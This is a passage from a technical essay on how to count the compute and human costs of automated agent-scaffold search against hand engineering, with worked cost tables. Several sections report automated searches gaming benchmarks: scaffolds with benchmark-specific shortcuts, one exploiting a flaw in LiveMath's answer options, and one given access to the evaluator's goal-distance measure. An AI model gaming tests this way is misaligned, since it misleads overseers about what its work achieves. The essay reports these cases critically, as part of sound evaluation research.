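The correction to the emissions estimate changes C0, while the argument about reuse changes n, so they need separate evidence. Even the original 284 tonnes would come to only 28 kilograms per model if 10,000 training runs used the design, while the corrected 3.2 tonnes would all fall on one model if nobody else adopted it. Patterson and colleagues could check C0 against records of the search, but n depends on whether other people use the design afterwards. A team that runs a scaffold search also has to forecast n before it knows whether the scaffold will transfer to other tasks or how soon it will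 be out of date.

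## Reasons to charge the search in full

A cautious reader could ignore forecasts of future use and charge the full cost of the search to the tasks the team already has. Whether this is fair depends on whether hand-made designs are charged the same way, how much of the search's gain carries over to new tasks, how long the scaffold stays in use, and whether the work recurs.

### Engineers reuse their designs too

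A search that runs once looks much cheaper than an engineer who starts again for every new kind of work. Suppose a company has ten kinds of document to process, a search costs $600, and an engineer's design costs $1,000.

| | One design for all ten kinds | A fresh design for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $600, or $60 per kind | $6,000, or $600 per kind |
| Engineer | $1,000, or $100 per kind | $10,000, or $1,000 per kind |

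Within either column, the search costs 60% as much as the engineer. Comparing one search for everything ($60) with fresh tuning by the engineer for each kind ($1,000) makes the engineer look almost 17 times as expensive. Comparing a fresh search for each kind ($600) with one hand-made design ($100) makes the search look six times as expensive. Reuse accounts for a factor of ten in both comparisons, regardless of who designed the scaffold.

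Engineers' designs are also reused across models. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding scaffold of about 100 lines, with four models. It solved between 59.8% and 74.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. If search compute is discounted because the resulting scaffold works with several models, the engineer hours spent on mini-SWE-agent should be discounted too.

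Comparing $60 with $1,000 is right if the searched scaffold handles all ten kinds of document unchanged and the hand-made one doesn't. A team may be in this position, but it would have to show this by running both scaffolds unchanged on the new documents. If each of the engineer's designs after the first takes half the time, ten of them cost $5,500, which is less than ten fresh searches.

### Gains that don't carry over

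A scaffold can earn back its cost only on tasks where it still does better than the alternative. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined how much of a search's gain is likely to last. They studied 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark. The methods were Meta-Harness, SkillOpt (which edits only a document of written instructions) and AHE (which edits prompts, tools and memory). For each combination, they split the gain on the search tasks into three parts:

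1. They score the starting scaffold and the searched one. If the difference isn't statistically significant, they stop.
2. They give the starting scaffold as much compute per task as the searched one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. Any improvement is the part of the gain that comes from extra compute.
3. An AI agent inspects the searched scaffold for shortcuts that depend on the benchmark, such as stored answers, and disables them. The drop in score is the part that comes from overfitting.
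4. Whatever is left might be a general improvement.

In symbols, with S for the score:

overfitting = S(searched) − S(searched, shortcuts disabled)

extra compute = S(starting, same compute) − S(starting)

remainder = S(searched, shortcuts disabled) − S(starting, same compute)

The three parts add up to the whole gain. A human reviewer checks how the agent matches compute and which shortcuts it disables. The agent can still miss some shortcuts, so the overfitting figure is a lower bound and the remainder is an upper bound.

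With one small Qwen model on SWE-bench, for example, the search raised the score by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 search tasks. The scaffold included a rule that warned the model when its patch was longer than the benchmark's usual fixes. By the published shares, overfitting accounts for three of those 13 tasks and extra compute for three, leaving seven.

The gain was significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. On average, Ding and colleagues attribute 54% of it to overfitting and 14% to extra compute, which leaves at most 32% as general improvement. The shares differ greatly between benchmarks, as these averages of the published results show:

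| Benchmark | Combinations with a significant gain | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research maths) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative association) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

A Meta-Harness search on ALFWorld produced a scaffold that solved every search task without ever calling the language model. The meta-agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, writing an ordinary program with a list of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object and fixed procedures for tasks such as cooling things in the fridge. The program also solved 93.3% of held-out games, including types of task that the search had never used. Ding and colleagues suspect that the meta-agent already knew the benchmark well.

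This scaffold would therefore have had an excellent result on a standard held-out test. In one sense that result would be fair, because anyone with 10,000 more ALFWorld games to play could run the scaffold without paying for any model calls. But its rules match the fixed wording of ALFWorld's tasks, so even small changes could break it. The search cost can be spread over more games of the same kind, but probably not over other household tasks.

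On LiveMath, all three search methods found the same flaw in the questions. One answer option, that a stronger result than the listed ones can be proven, appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and is correct every time. The pattern continues in the test questions, where one scaffold correctly answered all 53 that include this option but only 22 of the other 71. Users' own questions will rarely contain this flaw.

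Search does better on SWE-bench, where nearly all of its gain remains after the deductions. In one case, the search added a check for a general fault in how the scaffold read the model's commands. But with two of the models, the searched scaffold did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks, even though neither overfitting nor extra compute explained any of its gain on the search tasks. So even when most of a gain remains after the deductions, it may not carry over to new tasks.

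In the earlier example with a $60 search and a free hand-made design, a six-point gain meant the search broke even after 15,000 tasks. If only 32% of that gain carries over, it breaks even after about 47,000. If none of the gain carries over and the scaffold is no cheaper to run, the team never recovers the $60. A gain from extra compute doesn't justify spreading the search cost over many tasks either, because the team could have bought the same compute without searching and will pay for it again on every task.

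The 54% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, though. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 significant gains. Across the other eight, overfitting averages 3%, extra compute 32% and the remainder 66%. Ding and colleagues also audited only searched scaffolds. Engineers who tune on a benchmark can overfit to it too, and no one knows what the same audit would show for their scaffolds.

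Teams can reduce the problem by choosing the final scaffold on separate validation tasks. With Meta-Harness, this raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but it lowered the score in six of 16 combinations. The safest figure for a break-even calculation is the gain on held-out tasks that resemble the team's future work.

### When the model or the work changes

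A scaffold that works well today may not suit next year's model. Sengupta and Wang describe the search budget in HARBOR as a one-time cost to amortise, but they accept that any change to the tasks, the agent or the model requires a new search. They expect a team to run a few searches for each combination and to spread the cost only over the time that combination stays in use.

In their tuning, a self-review step hurt the small model, although the developers of a similar step had reported a benefit with Claude Sonnet. If a team keeps such a step after switching models, its agent could fail tasks it used to solve.

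A scaffold's lifespan can matter more than its cost. In a hypothetical example, a team handles 500 tasks a month and can get a scaffold from an automated search for $1,200 or from an engineer for $2,400.

| Time until replacement | Tasks handled | Search cost per task | Engineer's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,500 | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| 2 years | 12,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

If the searched scaffold saves 30 cents per task over the team's current one, the search pays for itself after 4,000 tasks, or eight months. The team loses $750 if the scaffold lasts three months and saves $2,400 if it lasts two years. A team that quotes a search cost of 10 cents per task is therefore predicting that its model and its work will stay much the same for two years.

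Sengupta and Wang reply that results from earlier searches on related agents or tasks can guide a later one. They infer this from how their statistical model works and have not measured the saving. If this guidance halved the cost of every search after the first, eight searches over two years would cost $5,400. The cost per task would fall from 80 cents to 45, which is still far above 10 cents.

Hand-made designs can also stop working when the model changes. Xia and colleagues wrote instructions telling a coding agent to make its own tools. On a sample of 50 issues, the instructions raised the success rate from 62% to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it from 44% to 14% with GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model.

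Short lifetimes therefore raise the cost per task on both sides, and they favour whichever side can redo its work more cheaply. In both rows of the table, the search costs half as much as the engineer. That ratio changes only if one design outlasts the other. If the engineer's scaffold lasts two years and the searched one lasts three months, the engineer costs 20 cents per task and the search costs 80 cents.

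### Tasks that come up only once

Some users have no later tasks over which to spread the cost of the search. A researcher who wants an agent to build one forecasting model may never need a similar agent again. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary scaffold search costs too much for people with many different open-ended tasks, because each new candidate needs a full run of the agent.

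The RHI method keeps one scaffold per task and revises it a few times. The scaffold is a long prompt that describes a team of agents, what each one does and what information they pass to each other. The agent attempts the task, and a language model judges whether the result is better than the previous attempt. A second model then rewrites the prompt using these judgements.

Each round takes one new run and one comparison. A search that compares ten candidates with each other would need ten runs and 45 comparisons. The difference in comparisons is smaller in practice, because many searches score each candidate instead of comparing every pair, but the difference of nine runs remains.

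Lee, Xu and colleagues tested RHI on 30 machine-learning research tasks that a language model wrote from job advertisements. With Claude Opus 4.8, language-model judges preferred the results after two revisions over those from the model's more expensive settings. The table gives the average cost per task, where 1 is the cost of the ordinary agent.

| Setting | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| RHI scaffold after two revisions | 1.69 |
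| Maximum reasoning effort | 2.19 |
| "Ultracode", with a built-in team of agents | 4.15 |

The cost of 1.69 is about 60% below that of ultracode, but it appears to cover only the last run. The paper says that cost often falls from one revision to the next, and a running total couldn't fall. A user has to run the agent with the initial scaffold and the first revision before getting the second. If those runs also cost about 1.69 each, the total is roughly 5.1 before judging and rewriting, which is more than ultracode.

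On the same assumption, the savings from using the finished scaffold would cover the cost of the two earlier runs on its second use if the alternative is ultracode, and on its seventh if the alternative is maximum effort. So even a method for one-off tasks may need some reuse before it saves money. Reuse could be difficult, because the instructions for passing information between agents became more specific to each task as the revisions went on. The better results may still justify the price, and Lee, Xu and colleagues also see the records of these runs as possible training data for later models.

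Live-SWE-agent has no separate search. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, and its instructions encourage it to write small programs while it works on an issue. After each step, it gets a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. In one case, it wrote a program to read an unusual library-catalogue format that the issue involved.

The cost of adapting is therefore part of the deployment cost. The table compares the two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

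| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.0% at $0.28 | 68.4% at $0.27 | falls from $0.43 to $0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% at $0.56 | 75.4% at $0.68 | rises from $0.79 to $0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% at $0.46 | 77.4% at $0.48 | stays at $0.62 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent costs an extra 12 cents per issue. A team would have to handle more than 180,000 issues before that extra cost matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 search, but only 2,500 to match a $300 search. So if a search that cheap could produce the same improvement without raising the running cost, a team with many issues would spend less by searching once.

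Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 issues. Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% with no prior search, while the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3% after 1,231 hours of search. The gap is only seven issues, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's figures come from earlier work, so the difference in search time is more convincing than the difference in scores.

Even with zero search time, the design took human work, because people wrote the instructions and the reminder, which are reused for every issue. On the sample of 50 issues, the instructions alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate only to 64%, and the rest of the gain came with the reminder.

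The agent also discards its tools after each issue, although many do similar jobs, such as editing or searching files. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful ones for later. That would avoid some repeated work, but the saved tools would be a reusable design, and their cost per task would again depend on how often the agent used them.

### Dividing by expected use

None of these arguments justifies charging every search in full. They do rule out dividing its cost by an unlimited number of future tasks. A fair rule is to divide by the tasks that the design will probably handle before the team replaces it:

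design cost per task = one-time cost / (tasks per month × months in use)

The same formula applies to an engineer's design, with its own estimate of months in use. Each new search or round of retuning adds a cost with its own period of use. The count should include only tasks on which the scaffold is expected to keep its advantage, so the scaffold should be tested on similar held-out tasks before the cost is divided. If a task comes up only once, the full cost applies to that one task.

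Researchers usually can't know how much use a scaffold will get, but they can publish the full cost of the search and state the number of tasks assumed in any per-task cost. A $22,000 search costs $22 per issue over 1,000 issues and 22 cents per issue over 100,000. At 500 issues a month, it would take almost 17 years to reach 100,000.

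## Which search costs to count

A team that publishes the full cost of a search has to decide which work to count. It could count only the run that found the winning scaffold, every run it started, or everything since the first week, including the time when the search system kept crashing. The largest of these totals can be several times the smallest, so the choice affects any comparison with engineer hours.

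### An itemised bill

A complete bill adds up like this:

search cost = set-up + sum over all runs of (evaluation + proposals + repair) + final selection

evaluation in one run = candidates × tasks × passes over each task × cost per evaluation call

Proposals are the tokens the meta-agent uses to read earlier results and write new candidates. Repair is the compute used to fix candidates that crash, and final selection is the extra testing that decides which of the best candidates to keep. Set-up is the compute used to get the search system working, while the hours people spend on it count as engineer time. The total also includes repeat runs with different random seeds and runs the team abandoned.

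In this invented example, each full run tests 30 candidates on 100 tasks, at 5 cents per evaluation call.

| Line | Calculation | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation calls in the winning run | 30 × 100 × $0.05 | $150 | $150 |
| Meta-agent tokens in the winning run | 30 × $2 | $60 | $210 |
| Repair of broken candidates in the winning run | 10 × $3 | $30 | $240 |
| Two more runs with different random seeds | 2 × $240 | $480 | $720 |
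| A fourth run, abandoned halfway | half of $240 | $120 | $840 |
| Final selection among three scaffolds | 3 × 400 × $0.05 | $60 | $900 |
| Set-up: trial runs while the system was faulty | | $300 | $1,200 |

At the rough developer cost of $104 an hour, the first line of the bill equals about an hour and a half of engineering, and the whole bill equals eleven and a half hours. The choice of which lines to count therefore changes the result by a factor of eight, while raising the wage from $75 to $300 changes it by a factor of four.

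Repeating the finished search once with the same settings should cost about $240. For a team asking whether its own project was worth the money, the relevant figure is $1,200. Quoting $240 next to the best score from three runs is misleading, because a single run usually scores worse than the best of three.

### Evaluation calls and meta-agent tokens

*AutoSaddler* reports the meta-agent's cost separately from the cost of evaluation. The meta-agent is a coding agent that diagnoses failures, patches the scaffold and tests the patch on a few training tasks. Only patches that help on those tasks are then tested on a development set of 65 tasks. The table shows the meta-agent's cost on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone. Each total is the published cost per patch multiplied by the number of patches.

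| Method | Patches | Meta-agent cost per patch | Meta-agent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, which edits only the prompt | 76 | $5.50 | $418 |
| Meta-Harness | 20 | $12.65 | $253 |
| AutoSaddler | 39 | $14.56 | $568 |

AutoSaddler cost only $1.91 more per patch than Meta-Harness, but it wrote almost twice as many patches, so its total meta-agent cost was more than double that of Meta-Harness.

Evaluation costs even more than the meta-agent. One evaluation call in *AutoSaddler* takes 20 model queries, 551,000 input tokens, 7,400 output tokens and more than three minutes. The paper gives no dollar figure, but at assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call costs $2.94. The roughly 1,000 calls that AutoSaddler needed to reach its best score would then cost about $2,900, five times its entire meta-agent bill. If nine tenths of the input came from a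 cache at a tenth of the price, the 1,000 calls would cost about $700, and evaluation would still be the largest expense by a small margin.

The number of calls also depends on where the count stops. AutoSaddler reached 67.7% on the development tasks after 391 calls, while Meta-Harness took 1,400 to reach its best score of 61.5%. The gap between the two scores is four tasks out of 65. Other stopping points give a smaller difference in cost:

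| Stopping point | AutoSaddler | Meta-Harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler at 67.7%, Meta-Harness at its best | 391 | 1,400 | 3.6 |
| Each method at its own best score | about 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| Whole search | about 1,700 | about 2,800 | 1.7 |

The figure of 1,700 runs is an estimate based on the published procedure, which has 50 iterations with six training runs each, plus 21 passes through the 65 development tasks. A team pays for the whole search unless it stops early, and it can't tell which score is the best until it has searched for a while longer.

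In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, simulation also takes more time than the meta-agent's work. Besides the ADAS searches described earlier, the study ran AFlow and KDLoop on the same four agents. ADAS and AFlow score each candidate on the full set of episodes, while KDLoop designs smaller experiments and keeps notes on what it has learned. These totals add up the four searches for each method:

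| Method | Simulator episodes | Meta-agent output tokens | Simulation hours | Meta-agent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 12,936 | 3.0 million | 59.9 | 24.7 |
| AFlow | 12,536 | 1.2 million | 35.9 | 10.0 |
| KDLoop | 7,534 | 2.2 million | at least 36.1 | 22.1 |

Simulation accounts for about 70% of the recorded hours. KDLoop used the fewest episodes, but its meta-agent ran for more than twice as long as AFlow's. Counting only episodes would leave out that extra time and make KDLoop appear to use less compute than it does.

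The token column counts only output, so it leaves out most of what the meta-agent processes. In AutoSaddler, the meta-agent reads or rereads about 170 tokens for every token it writes. Much of that input comes from a cache at a discount, but its cost can't be determined from a bill that lists only output.

### When the meta-agent may cost more

A search can reduce evaluation by testing each candidate on fewer tasks. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) chooses those tasks according to how earlier candidates did on them. A task's selection weight is based on p × (1 − p), where p is the share of past attempts that solved it. This value is highest when half the attempts succeeded and zero when all or none did. The method also gives some weight to tasks that no candidate has solved and tasks with few attempts. Because candidates are tested on different tasks, it adjusts their scores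 for each task's chance of selection.

Miyai and colleagues compared this method with three others on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using GPT-5.6 Luna to run the candidates. Each search tested ten candidates.

| Tasks for each candidate | Evaluation calls | Input tokens | Cost | Hours | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 890 | 2,888 million | $117 | 22.2 | 62.9% |
| 18 chosen by Task-CoEvolve | 180 | 579 million | $30 | 11.5 | 61.8% |
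| 18 new random tasks each time | 180 | 124 million | $8 | 9.6 | 59.6% |
| The same 18 random tasks | 180 | 223 million | $12 | 11.9 | 55.1% |

Task-CoEvolve cut input tokens by 80% and solved one fewer task out of 89. The three cheaper searches made the same number of evaluation calls, but one used almost five times as many tokens as another. Task-CoEvolve selects tasks that some candidates solve and others fail. These tend to be long, so its calls cost more. It solved only two more tasks than the search with new random tasks and cost nearly four times as much. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores, so the two-task difference could be luck.

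The call counts also appear to leave out the two starting scaffolds, which Miyai and colleagues ran on all 89 tasks. They argue that their method doesn't add these runs, since every search needs them. That is a fair reason to ignore them when comparing two searches, but a team still has to run them. Adding these 178 calls brings the totals to 1,068 for the full search and 358 for Task-CoEvolve, so the saving falls from 80% to 66%. Scoring the chosen scaffold on all 89 tasks takes Task-CoEvolve another 89 calls, which cuts the saving to 58%, because the full search already includes that score.

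The dollar figures seem to exclude the meta-agent too. In a second set of searches, the researchers ran a Qwen model on their own machines, and the paper lists no API cost for these, although a meta-agent still wrote the candidates. At the $12.65 per patch that *AutoSaddler* reports for Meta-Harness, ten candidates would cost about $127, which is more than the $117 for every evaluation call in the full search and over four times the $30 for Task-CoEvolve. This is only a rough guide because the benchmarks differ. In *AutoSaddler*, the same expensive model wrote and ran the candidates, but when a cheap model runs them, the meta-agent can plausibly become the largest cost.

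Search time follows the same pattern. The meta-agent took 2.4 to 3.3 hours to write the candidates, regardless of how many tasks the search used for testing. This was 11% to 15% of the time for the full search with GPT-5.6 Luna, but 21% to 29% for the Task-CoEvolve search. The meta-agent's share therefore matters more as a team saves more on evaluation.

### Calls of different sizes

The largest count in these studies is from *VideoEvolve* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where one search used 217,767 solver calls, each a single query to the video model. The method improves scaffolds that find the moment in a video matching a written description, and this search had 60 slots for proposed changes.

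Each solver call is small, averaging about 3,300 to 4,500 input tokens in the published tests of the seed and evolved scaffolds. If calls during the search were similar, the whole search used between 0.7 and 1.0 billion input tokens. The 890 runs of Terminal-Bench tasks used 2.9 billion, roughly three to four times as many.

The finished scaffold makes about 1.7 solver calls per query on TimeLens-Bench, one of the test sets, so the search used as many calls as the scaffold would need to answer about 126,000 queries. Luo and colleagues keep this one-time cost separate from the cost per query, as a break-even calculation requires. They don't report how many tokens GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that proposed the changes, used, so readers can't tell whether it cost more than evaluation.

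### Repeats and final selection

Search results vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a method works. *AutoSaddler* uses one search per method for its main results because searches are expensive, then adds a second on GAIA2. The scaffolds from AutoSaddler's two searches scored 60.7% and 58.6% on 112 test tasks, while the default scaffold scored 51.5%. A user who plans to run one search can count the cost of one, but should expect a score closer to the average than to 60.7%.

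In the embodied-agent study, the researchers repeated three of the twelve searches twice each. More than 75% of the recorded edits overlapped across the runs of each search, so the repeats mostly confirmed what the search tends to find. The published bill leaves out these six extra searches. That suits a reader who wants the price of one search, but confidence in the result came partly from the omitted runs.

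Checking the chosen scaffold can be worth much more than the compute it uses. For SmartWay, a navigation agent, the ADAS search appeared to raise the success rate by 4 points, but on held-out episodes the new scaffold did 9 points worse than the original. Three passes through the 100 held-out episodes took 300 runs, about 14% as many as the search. A team that left this check out of its budget could have deployed the worse scaffold.

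A cheap search may also require more spending to choose among its candidates. In a text classification experiment, Miyai and colleagues scored all 60 candidates from one Task-CoEvolve search on the full validation set. The candidate the search had picked ranked twelfth, with 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. The search had used 1,560 evaluations, and scoring all the candidates took 7,800. Testing only the ten most promising candidates on all 130 validation examples would take 1,300 evaluations. That would still nearly double the number used by the search, and the best candidate might not be among the ten.

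A comparison should count tests that only measure the finished scaffold for both automated search and manual design, or for neither. These tests don't influence which scaffold the search picks, and a hand-made scaffold would need them too. On GAIA2, AutoSaddler's final test covers 300 tasks three times, or 900 evaluation calls, almost as many as the search needed to reach its best score.

### Who pays for failed runs

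One view is that search costs should include failed attempts. AutoSaddler rejected 19 of its 39 patches and GEPA rejected 58 of 76, and neither method could have produced only the good ones. Counting the rejected patches raises AutoSaddler's meta-agent cost from $14.56 to about $28 per accepted patch. Failures can also help the search. After one AutoSaddler patch cut the development score to 33.8%, the meta-agent returned to an earlier scaffold, dropped the harmful changes and kept the ones that had worked.

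The embodied-agent system instead discards an iteration if its candidate breaks, and continues as if the iteration had never happened. This keeps broken code out of the search's memory, but it also leaves the compute that iteration used out of the published total, which counts only completed evaluations. Small trial runs limit the loss, since each candidate has to finish three to eight episodes, with up to three retries, before the system spends an hour or two on a 100-episode evaluation. A crash during that longer evaluation would waste much more, and the published totals don't show how often this happened.

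The opposing view is that some failures come from set-up mistakes that a second user wouldn't repeat. Smith (2026) gives a candid example in *The Little Scientist*. Smith built a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and tests algorithms for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The system searches for an algorithm, not an agent scaffold, but its costs have the same structure.

| Stage | Agent runs | Tokens |
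|---|---|---|
| First search | 1,588 | 97.6 million |
| Second agent, which suggested new directions | 63 | 33.5 million |
| Search after the main repairs | 500 | 97.9 million |
| Total | 2,151 | 229.0 million |

In the first search, 49 runs in a row produced no accepted improvement. Smith found that the artificial benchmark didn't reflect performance on real data. The evaluation program was also deleting its detailed results before the agent could read them. Smith attributes the 131 million tokens used in the first two stages, 57% of the total, to finding out what infrastructure was missing. By this account, applying the system to a new problem would take only about 100 million tokens.

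That estimate is probably optimistic. Once someone has fixed the problem of deleted results in shared code, later users won't run into it. The poor benchmark is harder to leave out of the count, because a user with a different problem has to build a new benchmark and may make new mistakes. The 100 million comes from a search on the original problem, run after Smith had replaced the benchmark.

An even smaller figure in the paper, 10.2 million tokens, is doubtful. Smith reports that the final stage reached its best score at run 52, after about that many tokens, and that the other 448 runs only checked that nothing better would turn up. But Smith also dates the best score to 29 July, the last day of that stage, and reports that the 500 agent runs produced only 64 evaluated algorithms. The 10.2 million is 52 times the average tokens per agent run. If "run 52" means the 52nd evaluated algorithm,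 the search had probably used around 80 million tokens by then.

Smith later removed parts of the system to see which ones helped. Seven of the ten versions tested did no better than repeatedly asking the same model for a new algorithm and keeping the best. The full system did worse than this repeated sampling, at seven to eight times the token cost. A second user might therefore avoid building much of the search system, as well as repeating the set-up mistakes. But Smith learned this only by building the system and paying for more experiments, so the finding doesn't reduce what the project cost.

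The embodied-agent study had both kinds of failure. In one SmartWay search, AFlow gave the agent access to the evaluator's measure of distance to the goal, which a real agent wouldn't have. The researchers excluded the resulting scaffold after 2,000 episodes and 11.3 hours of simulation. A second user could block access to that measure before starting. By contrast, ADAS spent 2,100 episodes on a question-answering agent without beating the original. The researchers identified no set-up error behind this, so a second user could easily run as many episodes and also find no improvement.

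Each view is right about a different total. The first team's total should include every failure, because the team paid for them all. An estimate of what a second user would spend can leave out a failure if the fix is available and works for the new task, but it should include the rejected candidates and unlucky runs that any search produces. Publishing both totals would let readers see how much of the claimed saving depends on those failures not happening again.

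### Prices without a protocol

Quoted prices for whole searches can hide all of these choices. The quoted price is about $300 for Meta Agent Search, the search algorithm in ADAS, and about $15 for Gödel Agent, a system that rewrites its own code. The figures come from different models and protocols, so the twentyfold gap doesn't show that one method searches more efficiently. The difference in models alone could account for it, since the earlier comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GLM showed a gap of about 150 times.

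Token totals don't solve the problem either. Smith puts 229 million tokens at "a few hundred dollars", while the full search in *Task-CoEvolve* used more than twelve times as many input tokens and cost $117. The searches used different models, and the $117 seems to leave out the meta-agent's cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 excludes the two baseline runs.

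## Which human costs to count

The human side needs a bill as detailed as the search's. An engineer who logs nine hours has probably also paid for model calls while testing, and a colleague may have checked the result. A complete bill would be:

human cost = loaded wage × (design hours + review hours) + evaluation calls + AI assistance + inherited designs

Design hours include time spent on attempts the engineer threw away, and evaluation calls include tests of those attempts. AI assistance means the tokens a coding assistant uses. Inherited designs are the published scaffolds and techniques the engineer started from.

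The example below is invented. It uses the same 5 cents per evaluation call as the $1,200 search in the previous section, a developer cost of $104 an hour, and a price of zero for anything inherited.

| Line | Calculation | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the version the team kept | 6 × $104 | $624 | $624 |
| Hours on discarded attempts | 3 × $104 | $312 | $936 |
| Evaluation calls while tuning | 40 test rounds × 200 tasks × $0.05 | $400 | $1,336 |
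| Coding assistant | | $40 | $1,376 |
| Review by a second engineer | 1 × $104 | $104 | $1,480 |

If only the nine design hours are counted, the engineer costs $936, which is less than the $1,200 search. The engineer's full cost is $1,480, which makes the search cheaper. But the $1,200 leaves out the hours that people spend on the search. Three hours of setting it up and reading its output would raise its cost to $1,512, making the engineer slightly cheaper again.

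Automated searches also require people to spend time reading the generated code. Hu and colleagues inspected their meta-agent's code for harmful behaviour and ran it in isolated containers. They don't say how long the inspection took.

### Test runs in hand tuning

Counting only hours understates the resources engineers use, most of all when they can run large test suites, because it leaves out the compute for those runs. An engineer with few test runs has to read the logs and work out why a task failed. With plenty of runs, the engineer can instead try twenty wordings and keep the best one, which is a small search run by hand. This takes little working time because the machine does most of the comparing.

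These costs are rarely reported, but Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) give some in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They tuned scaffolds by hand for 19 tasks, including RuleArena, which tests whether an agent can apply airline baggage fees, US tax rules and NBA player rules. They mention in a footnote that some badly planned experiments on RuleArena cost hundreds of dollars. A whole ADAS search on maths or reading comprehension cost about $300, so a few careless rounds of hand tuning can cost as much in compute as an automated search.

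The dollar figure doesn't show how much testing they did. In their published results, an agent that chooses its own next step costs about $3 per 100 RuleArena tasks on average, so $300 would buy roughly 10,000 task runs. One version with a different set of tools cost $68.40 per 100 tasks on the NBA rules, so $300 would buy fewer than 450. To be useful, a record of human costs therefore has to list calls and tokens as well as money, as the record for the search does.

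### Six weeks of hand tuning

Kumar and colleagues say they know of no published data on systematically engineering agents across several benchmarks in a common set-up, so each coauthor built and tuned scaffolds for one to three benchmarks over about six weeks. They jokingly call the method "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. They tried different tools, prompts and agent loops on validation data and kept separate test data for the final scores.

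Simpler scaffolds, in which the programmer fixed the order of the steps, scored 64% on average and cost $0.70 per 100 tasks. Scaffolds in which the model chose each next step, using the same tools, averaged 56% and cost $1.66 per 100 tasks.

The study shows what hand tuning can achieve, but it doesn't give the hours. The coauthors also reviewed literature and improved their shared software during the six weeks, so even a rough total depends on an assumption about how they divided their time:

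| Assumed time on tuning | Nine coauthors over six weeks | Per task | Cost per task at $104 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week | 2,160 hours | 114 hours | $11,800 |
| 8 hours a week | 432 hours | 23 hours | $2,400 |

The first row is close to an upper limit unless the coauthors worked long weeks. The wage is also doubtful, because most of them are current or future master's students. A student's hour costs less than a professional developer's, but a professional might have needed fewer hours.

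Without the engineers' hours, no one can use the study's comparison of human and automated design to calculate how much search compute replaces an hour of engineering. On eight of the tasks, the hand-made scaffolds averaged 55%, while the learned versions averaged between 62% and 76% when a program revised a fixed sequence of steps over several rounds.

### Hours recalled afterwards

Researchers could ask the engineers how long they worked, but people don't judge their own productivity reliably. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, developers misjudged their own speed. This is a reason to trust logged hours more than recalled ones. The trial doesn't show how large the error in a recalled total would be, because it concerned speed rather than total hours.

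Even a modest error in the engineers' remembered hours changes the break-even exchange rate noticeably. In the opening example, 30 hours by hand gave a rate of (30 − 6) / 12 = 2 hours per unit. If the engineers had actually worked 40 hours, the rate would be (40 − 6) / 12, or about 2.8. If they had worked 20, it would be about 1.2.

A log of engineer hours can also be misleading if its rules are unclear. One full test of the HARBOR scaffold takes about two hours, and an engineer waiting for the result may be idle or working on something else. The simplest rule is to count waiting time only when the engineer can't do other work, and to report the clock time separately. Engineers should also record their time by task as they work, because six weeks of mixed duties are hard to separate later.

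If nobody kept a log, timestamps on code changes and test runs can show how many versions the engineer tried and over what period, but not the thinking between versions. A paper that uses such records should state that its hours were inferred, just as it should state when an engineer recalled them.

### Prompt length as a measure of effort

Since data on engineer hours are hard to get, some researchers measure what the engineer produced instead. *MetaGen* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model work together on a question. The system writes a role for each copy, such as planner or checker, and decides which copies exchange messages. The paper uses the size of the handwritten prompts to estimate "human authoring cost" and compares it with accuracy. On HumanEval (programming problems) and MMLU, MetaGen is more accurate than its rivals for the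 same amount of handwritten text, and its lead is largest when that amount is small.

This supports the claim that MetaGen needs less handwritten text. It doesn't show that MetaGen needs less human time, because the paper doesn't record working time or check whether longer prompts took longer to write.

There are good reasons to doubt that prompt length tracks engineer effort. In *The Prompt Report*, an accidentally duplicated email lengthened the prompt with no design effort, while ten later variations took time but left the length of the best prompt unchanged. Length measures only the text that remains, and much of the work in tuning goes into text that the engineer deletes. If an engineer spends three hours cutting a prompt from 900 words to 300, the effort measured by length falls by two thirds even though the engineer has done more work.

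Code causes a similar problem. A "pseudo-tool" sends a small part of the task to a language model with its own instructions. Kumar and colleagues often replaced pseudo-tools with ordinary Python, which takes programming time but removes a prompt. Judged by prompt length alone, the scaffold would seem to have taken less work to build after this change than before it.

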